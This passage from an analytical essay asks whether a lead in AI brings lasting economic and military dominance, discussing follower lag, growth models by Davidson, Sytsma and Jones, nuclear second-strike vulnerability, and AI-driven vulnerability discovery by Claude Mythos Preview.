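| What the follower does | Months behind after a year | Gap in capability, in months of progress at the old pace |
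|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 10 | 20 |
| Doubles its pace on reaching the level where the leader sped up | 8 | 16 |
| Doubles its pace at the same time as the leader | 4 | 8 |

In the first case, the leader makes 24 months of old-pace progress and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from 8 months to 20. But the leader passed the follower's current level only ten months ago, so the usual measure rises by only two months. In the second case, the usual measure doesn't change, although the gap in capability has doubled. In the third case, the follower seems to have halved the leader's advantage, but the gap in capability is the same as before.

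The same lag in months gives the leader a larger advantage when AI progresses faster. If time horizons, the length of tasks AI can handle, double every seven months, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks twice as long as the follower can. If they double every 3.6 months, its tasks are almost four times as long. A company or government that wanted to exploit its lead would care about both how long it has a capability to itself and how much more it can do than its rivals in that time.

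The evidence for 2026 doesn't clearly fit any one row. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models seem to fit the last row best. On its index, the best models gained 14 points a year from September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would equal a lag of about seven months, but the measured lag was only four months. This suggests that the frontier had begun to move faster without leaving open-weight models further behind in points. CAISI's figure of eight months and Ahmed's of nine fit the first two rows better, but they come from different methods, so they don't establish a trend.

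Chips probably limit how much followers can speed up. Any company can use AI in its own research, and open-weight models are good enough to help. But AI systems that do research need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. As AI does more of the research, a shortage of chips increasingly means a shortage of researchers. China has stayed close while people did most of the work. The large American lead in compute has mattered surprisingly little so far, but it could matter more from now on.

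### Observations that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a regular comparison of American and Chinese models on unpublished tests, with the gap reported in both months and points. If the gap in points kept growing through several rounds of Chinese releases, leads would be compounding. If it stayed level or shrank while the frontier accelerated, ideas would be spreading fast enough to prevent compounding. The comparison should also include the best models that companies keep for themselves because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's acceleration is much harder to see in its public models alone.

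Researchers would need to repeat METR's study at other companies. A similar speed-up at DeepSeek or Moonshot would mean that followers also gain from automated research, but finding none would support the dominance view. A Chinese company might not allow such a study, but other American companies could, and their results would show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its nearest rivals.

If Chinese models keep pace after American companies have cut off most distillation, then distillation was never the main reason they kept up. If a Chinese company trains a model entirely on Chinese chips and still matches the best American models within a few months, then chip controls can't preserve a long lead.

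The last test is whether the acceleration continues. If Anthropic's pace keeps rising without faster growth in its computing power, the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. If the pace settles at around twice the old rate, AI will have greatly sped up research without producing the runaway progress that the dominance argument depends on.

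## Whether an early lead becomes lasting economic dominance

The country with the best AI will dominate the world economy only if its output keeps growing faster than everyone else's for many years. Past technological leaders did not manage this, so the case for lasting dominance depends on something about AI that would make economic leads grow instead of fade.

### Why larger economies might grow faster

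In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone.

Economies now grow roughly exponentially, expanding by a similar percentage each year. Suppose two countries produce 60 and 40 units of output and both grow by 3% a year. After 30 years they produce about 146 and 97. Both are much richer, but the first still produces one and a half times as much as the second.

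Davidson expects AGI, together with robots that can do physical work, to change this pattern. A country can't spend its income on producing more adult workers next year, but it could spend it on more AI systems and robots. These would produce more income, which would pay for still more of them. Growth might then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. His simple formula for this is

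*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, a country's growth rate is always *k* times its current output, so larger economies grow faster.

If *k* is 0.0005, the economies producing 60 and 40 initially grow at 3% and 2% a year. After 30 years they produce 600 and 100, and are growing at 30% and 5%. The larger country's share of their joint output has risen from 60% to 86%.

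A little over three years later, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can't hold forever. Davidson's argument only requires it to hold until output doubles every couple of years, and he thinks output could eventually double within weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, so the others would outgrow it if it cut itself off while they kept trading. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

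Even a bloc that large would lose output by splitting off. If the economies of 60 and 40 traded freely and grew as one, the formula would start both at 5% growth, and the larger country would produce 120 after ten years. By itself it would produce only 86, and its share of joint output would have risen from 60% to just 63%. In this example, a country that seeks dominance loses output early and has to wait for most of the benefit.

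No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on companies in several countries, including ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get terms that preserved its lead.

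This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. If the only suppliers of some essential machine were in the rest of the world, the leader might lose much more than its rivals, which would weaken its threat.

### Britain's industrial lead

The United States produces 25% of world output, so it would have to double its share to pass half without its allies. Davidson finds this plausible because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, since a 25% share cannot itself grow eightfold.

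The growth in Britain's share of world output depends heavily on the starting date. Angus Maddison estimates that the share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 9% in 1870, but it was already about 3% in 1700, so it roughly tripled after that. A similar tripling would bring the United States only to about half of world output, the level at which Davidson's argument begins to apply.

Britain also failed to keep its technology to itself. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Despite the ban, Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton-spinning machines in Derbyshire, left for America in 1789 and helped set up a successful spinning mill in Rhode Island. Sytsma cites Britain as a case in which other countries caught up despite efforts to stop them. Britain led the world in industry for decades, but its share of world output never rose much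 above 9%.

### How technology could spread after AGI

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. Rivals can learn from a leader's announcements, as they did from OpenAI's o1, and they can buy its robots or chips and take them apart.

The leading country's own companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. AI that can think still needs workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in existing German factories how to build robots. If several American companies competed to offer this service, German firms might keep most of the gains. The robots and the next generation they helped build would also be in Germany.

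The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose income and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He considers two situations in which someone might make that effort. The United States and its allies could extend their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group could seize power in the leading country.

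Human engineers might need months or years to understand a new machine well enough to copy it, and by then a leader with superhuman AI could have replaced it with a better one. Followers with AI almost as good as the leader's could copy much faster. A long lead in AI capability would therefore slow the spread of new technology in the rest of the economy, while a lead of a few months might slow it only briefly.

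### The problem of precedent

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might then split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them exclude the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later exclude the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer a rule against excluding anyone.

Davidson thinks a bloc could keep some of its members from breaking away if they all shared an ideology, such as support for democracy, that no smaller group within the bloc could use against the others. A single country can prevent this more easily because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

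He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the United States or an American-led bloc from passing 90% of world output. He thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world.

### Resources in space

A country could also gain by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have an enormous advantage.

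Davidson distinguishes between space resources increasing a country's economic dominance and making that dominance last. Suppose a country that already produces 90% of world output takes 90% of the solar system's energy. Its share hasn't changed, but its dominance no longer depends on better technology. Other countries would otherwise catch up once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, but controlling those resources could make its lead permanent.

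Space would help a country *become* dominant only if the first to arrive could take a share of space's resources much larger than its share of the world economy. Davidson thinks this is possible but doesn't try to settle the question. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist, and he deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

### RAND's model of two economies

Davidson's formula omits diffusion, the force he considers most likely to defeat his argument. Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and includes both the forces that widen a lead and the forces that close it.

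The model tracks the gaps between them in technology (*x*), deployment (*z*), hardware (*h*) and income per person (*y*). Deployment means how widely each economy uses AI. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the two are equal and an income gap of about 4.6 means the leader is 100 times richer. The leader begins with outside advantages that fade after some months. From then on, the gaps change at these rates:

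- Technology: λ₁*x* + β*z*. The number λ₁ describes how the technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative if copying closes the gap and positive if better AI helps the leader pull further ahead. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely.
- Deployment: ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ(*z* − *h*). Better AI gets more use (ρ), while the follower gradually catches up in using it (λ₂, which is negative). The last term applies only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and it represents a shortage of chips, data centres or power.
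- Hardware: μ*y* + λ₃*h*. A richer country can build more (μ), while the follower gradually builds up its own capacity (λ₃, also negative).

If investment responds quickly, the income gap is *x* + *z*. When hardware is scarce, *h* replaces *z* in both this sum and the technology equation, because learning from AI requires having the chips to run it.

A λ₁ of −0.14 would halve the technology gap about every five years if nothing else affected it. A lead can keep growing in three ways.

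| Route | How the gap grows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | Better AI speeds up the leader's work on still better AI | λ₁ > 0 |
| Development flywheel | Wider use improves the AI, and better AI gets wider use | βρ > λ₁λ₂ |
| Hardware reinvestment | Income pays for hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the AI | βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) |

Sytsma illustrates the flywheel by setting λ₁ and λ₂ to −0.2 and β and ρ to 0.9. The lead grows even though technology spreads quickly, because βρ (0.81) is larger than λ₁λ₂ (0.04). In his "scaling wall" example, where AI progress slows, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because βρ (0.005) is now smaller than λ₁λ₂ (about 0.06).

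On the hardware route, a chip shortage can protect the leader. It slows the leader's use of AI, but a poorer follower can't afford to expand as fast, so a country could have models as good as its rival's and still fall further behind. The highest value Sytsma allows for μ corresponds to spending 10% of national output a year on AI infrastructure, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. World spending on cloud computing in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world output.

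### The results of 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition each time. He ran 4,000 simulations, divided equally among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and between fast and slow investment.

The two economies converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the scenario. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. From an equal start, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a gap that large. Longer head starts and faster investment made these extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how often the economies converged.

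Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Another 80 runs reached that gap through hardware reinvestment, and only two through the development flywheel alone, because a shortage of hardware soon limits growth in AI use. The median time to reach the gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed from the start that technology was self-reinforcing. That is roughly 2,500 of the 4,000. In this model a positive λ₁ always makes the lead grow, so every run that converged must be among the other 1,500. Combining this with his published totals gives a more useful picture:

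| | Converge | Diverge, but less than a hundredfold | Reach a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With self-reinforcing technology | 0% | about 22% | about 78% |
| Without it | about 56% | about 38% | about 5% |

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI technology is self-reinforcing in this sense should expect a hundredfold gap in about 20% of cases, while someone who puts the chance at 80% should expect that gap in about 63% of cases. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the value of λ₁, which the simulations can't determine.

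Sytsma's upper limit for λ₁ doesn't settle this either. He starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and uses a fourfold speed-up. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of a country's technology and a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after copying. This gives about 0.5, but the calculation would give a positive number for any speed-up because it assumes that some of the leader's advantage remains after copying.

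A diverging lead can still fall short of dominance. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. However, the equations also let a gap grow without limit. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, even runaway leads would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very high level.

### Acting after the gap has opened

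Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was already five times richer. The stronger of his two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. The other, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

In its strongest form, full-stack denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 11.5% of the runs with it. When a gap still formed in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, full-stack denial delayed it by just over a year on average. Containment prevented a hundredfold gap in 19.3% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology and 0.8% of the runs with it. The 92.8% and 19.3% figures each come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

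Strong denial worked better when applied earlier, at a smaller income gap, where it prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps even when technology was self-reinforcing. Once better AI is producing better AI, restricting what the leader earns or builds does little to stop the process.

It is hard to see who could carry out full-stack denial. The country now restricting its rival's access to chips is the leader, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would need control over something the leader couldn't replace. ASML's machines might give Europe such control, but the leader would have strong reason to build its own machines before the gap became obvious.

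### Whether AI progress feeds on itself

The best evidence on self-reinforcement comes from research on how AI improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews that evidence. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among its authors, as are researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main measure is the return to research effort, *r*, which compares how quickly a growing AI workforce adds to research with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After AI has taken over all AI research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

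Several things could prevent or slow an intelligence explosion. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause one if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but researchers don't yet know whether experiments must grow this way. Training a model can also take three months or more, however clever its designers are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that researchers can't do all their work at the same time. Even a million AI researchers may have to wait for the result of one experiment before they know what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that extra chips for running AI researchers would become less useful if people still had to choose the research questions.

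Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point.

Even a reliable estimate of *r* would not give the sign of Sytsma's λ₁, because followers' progress could accelerate along with the leader's.

A country also needs more than better software to grow rich. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops, in which discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces unlimited growth within six years. Davidson and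 colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

### The economists' case for weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks bottlenecks will keep growth slow for a long time. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers do some tasks almost for free, but people still have to do the rest. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

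Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links matter. Their key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. Total output then rises by a factor of

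(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Cognitive work might account for a third of the economy. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by a little less than a fifth.

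How much more productive cognitive work would raise output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by half. If σ is 0.75, it would more than triple output, and if σ is 1, the gain would be infinite.

By the same formula, output could depend heavily on the last few tasks to be automated. If machines did 95% of the economy's work with infinite productivity and σ were 0.3, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. For a hundredfold gain, machines would have to do all but about 1/46,000 of the work. AI that meets a definition of AGI covering "nearly all" work could therefore produce a very different economy from AI that meets a definition covering all of it.

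Sytsma mostly leaves out weak links, because AI in his main model can replace people perfectly. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that the bottleneck from human work disappears once AI does most of the work. But he considers only cases in which AI and people substitute for each other fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution between them were below 1, as Jones and Tonetti think it is between tasks, the bottleneck would get worse as AI spread. The two elasticities are not the same, since AI can also take over new tasks, but the hundredfold gaps depend on AI eventually taking over almost all tasks.

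### How slow the acceleration could be

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which machines take over more tasks in both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, US economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are just 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. The simulated results for the next 75 years look almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people are always needed for some.

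In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at about 4% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The results are preliminary and rest partly on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks machines had taken over in each year. The simulations are also based on earlier machines, most of which could not learn new tasks by themselves. If AI could automate work much faster than the computer industry did, even the second simulation would be too slow.

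Slow growth also makes it harder for a leading country to dominate. A country growing half a percentage point a year faster than a rival would take almost 140 years to double its income relative to the rival's, and its technology could spread during that time. If weak links hold back growth in every country, they also protect countries that adopt AI late from falling far behind.

### The American economy in 2026

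Official statistics show solid but not exceptional productivity growth in the US. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau first estimated 3.6%, which shows how uncertain quarterly figures are. Over the whole year, productivity rose 2.4%. It has averaged 2.3% growth a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

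These figures are much closer to Jones and Tonetti's first simulation than to their second. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, so there is no sign yet of factories where robots rapidly build more robots.

Other figures are consistent with a larger effect. At corporations outside finance, productivity rose 5.0% over the year and profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. Workers' pay fell to 52.7% of business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automated production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share. So far, only the fall in labour's share is clearly visible, and it can have other causes, such as workers' weaker bargaining power or larger firms. Higher profits can also come from higher prices.

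To tell whether an economic gap is opening between the United States and China, we have to compare growth in both countries. If AI raised growth equally in each, both would become richer, but neither would gain an advantage over the other. China's official growth rate has been higher than America's for decades, so a lasting reversal would be a much clearer sign of American dominance than a single year of strong American growth.

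### What governments and companies could measure

The sign of λ₁ matters most. Researchers could help determine it by repeatedly comparing leading and trailing models, while accounting for how many chips each company has. They would also need better estimates of *r*. To improve those estimates, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. They suggest that governments consider making such reports compulsory, because much of this information exists only inside the companies.

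Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI use is spreading, what share of their income countries reinvest in hardware, and how much developers learn from wider use. If models with the most users don't improve faster than equally well-funded rivals, the feedback loop between use and improvement is weak. If the leading country's share of the world's computing power keeps rising along with its income from AI, it could still gain lasting dominance through hardware, even if its models are no better than anyone else's.

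Prices and wages would help to show how much the need for human work limits growth. If people still have to do essential work, that work should take a growing share of spending as AI makes everything else cheaper. Nursing, repairs and building work would become relatively expensive, and labour's share of income would eventually stop falling. If labour's share kept falling while growth rose well above its historical range, machines would be taking over the last of the essential work, and a country that reached this point years before its rivals could begin to outgrow them.

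## Whether an AI lead brings military superiority

The American economy is almost 15 times as large as Russia's and almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to coerce either country. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) attribute this largely to nuclear weapons. They expect the same weapons to limit what the winner of an AI race could do.

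An AI lead could still be very useful in war. With better intelligence, planning and drones, the leading country might defeat a country that has no nuclear weapons, or win a limited clash with one that has them. Dominating a nuclear power is much harder, because the leading country would have to threaten its territory or its government's survival without fearing nuclear retaliation.

### What protects a nuclear power

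Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If two countries both have it, neither can strike first without risking its own destruction. The United States spreads its weapons among missile silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places.

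An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all these weapons first, cutting them off from their commanders, or shooting down whatever was launched. A LawAI commentary points out that if AI can't make any of this possible, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world. If AI can, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever is ahead.

Nuclear weapons protect a country less well in smaller disputes. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat of all-out nuclear war was too risky to be believable. An AI lead could therefore matter a great deal in a clash over shipping or a remote island, even if both sides' nuclear arsenals stayed safe. But the stronger side wouldn't always win. Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance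 of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will accept a higher risk of escalation.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely works underwater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could still face devastating retaliation.

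Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first deployment, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service.

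Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold speed-up rather than forecast it, and they support it with research that uses AI to help look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea, where the sensors might detect a submarine's metal hull. As of early 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

The most detailed recent assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), is much less alarming. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that AI improves detection only by processing the sounds that underwater microphones pick up, and that the improvement is gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

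A forecast in decades is less reassuring if AI speeds up science, since two decades of ordinary progress would take two years at ten times the pace. But faster research can't change how seawater absorbs radio waves. A search of whole oceans would also still require building sensors, ships and underwater drones, and operating some of them in waters that the other side controls.

A country whose submarines were being hunted would respond, perhaps by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its submarines near home, where its own sensors and ships could protect them. But such responses can come late. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the Navy could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

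### Finding mobile missiles

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. If an AI system greatly reduced the area where a truck could be, an attacker would need far fewer warheads to destroy the truck, even without knowing its exact location.

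Many of the countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the leader's. A country can hang nets over roads, build decoys, send fewer radio signals, or drive its launchers faster so that an attacker has to search a larger area for them. It could also use whatever AI it has to feed false information into the channels that American intelligence watches.

An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear-armed country has to succeed against almost every target. If the country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. For a 99% chance of destroying all 100, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. It would also have to destroy the submarines and silos within the same few minutes, without having rehearsed on the real targets.

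### Missile defence and its cost

An attacker with good missile defences could risk leaving a few enemy weapons intact. But the defences would have less than half an hour to track missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish real warheads from decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy described American plans for a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

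Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military equipment by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s, but only for the country that leads in AI. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so interceptors aren't worth building, but they would be if AI cut their price to $100,000. The leader could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with enough satellites to watch the world's roads and oceans.

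His numbers don't quite support this. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and the other side could still add much cheaper decoys.

Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious. Pimpale's evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between about half and 70% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to eliminate two-thirds to four-fifths of the cost of making and launching the rockets. Pimpale expects some of those savings, because the price of many components mostly reflects the cost of designing and testing them.

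Pimpale's satellites would also have to find submarines. He cites research showing that space-based radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and that lasers can reach submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Sanchez found that space-based sensors pose no meaningful near-term threat. Pimpale thinks that only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously.

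### Interfering with command systems

A country that can't send orders to its weapons may not be able to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way AI could threaten a country's command networks, though he finds it hard to assess how well the defences would hold. An attack might not have to disable a network permanently, because a delay could give the attacker time to find more launchers.

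Nuclear powers have prepared for attacks on their leaders and command systems. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some American, Russian and Chinese bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

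An intruder would need continuous access to networks that the other side watches closely, and the intrusion, if discovered, might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The intruder would also have to rely on software it had tested only on a model of the target.

### How much success would be enough

Experts disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Most academic theorists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons survived, they could do such terrible damage to the United States that destroying the rest wouldn't matter. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI that could find 90% of a rival's weapons would change little if the theorists are right, but if limiting damage matters, it would make American threats more believable, even if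 a first strike remained extremely risky.

Deterrence also weakens if the leader can turn better AI into military capability faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would notice sensors spreading across the oceans, but might not notice a sudden improvement in how well AI interprets existing satellite images. He and Lalwani think political and institutional obstacles would outlast many of the technical ones, since a government would still have to integrate a new system into its forces and decide to trust it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not reliable enough to justify the risk.

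Fear of such a strike could be dangerous even if no state could carry one out. A worried government might build more warheads, or let junior officers launch missiles without orders from the capital. Horowitz (2026) argues that the less confidence states have in their second-strike capability, the more likely they are to integrate AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

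Hacking is the clearest current example of better AI bringing a military advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

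The improvement was abrupt. Anthropic's previous best model could almost never turn a set of known browser flaws into working attacks, while Mythos Preview did so at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview could also carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

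Anthropic let defenders use the model first because it expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some of them might not be careful about who used theirs. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It kept the model from the general public while it worked on safeguards.

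Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the best record of what this achieved. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of these bugs, which Mozilla fixed in a single release, and roughly 37 of the others, almost three-quarters of the total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity.

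A high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could have taken over the browser, since that usually requires combining several flaws. Mozilla's logs also show that the model repeatedly tried a way through Firefox's defences that engineers had already closed with a design change, and failed each time. So good design can withstand a much better attacker.

More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and Mozilla had spent months building a system to check and sort the model's findings. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). That may be true of a browser with a skilled team and frequent updates, but it is less likely for a power station that runs old software and can't easily shut down for repairs.

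### How long the head start lasted

The defenders' head start probably lasted about half a year. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well behind the newest frontier models at hacking. But by October, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Other American companies' models could therefore do the same kind of work within six months of Anthropic's announcement.

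Attackers were also using more AI by then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency found that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, so they aren't evidence that attackers had anything as good as Mythos Preview.

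Half a year was enough time to fix a browser but far too little to fix all software. A government that had kept such a model secret could have spent those months collecting flaws for its spies to use.

### Secret weaknesses in encryption

Governments, banks and armies need years to replace an encryption method that has become unsafe, much longer than it takes to repair a browser. An enemy can also store encrypted messages now and read them once it learns how to break the encryption.

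Several American laboratories used AI to find weaknesses in encryption in late 2026. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption that some systems still use, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026).

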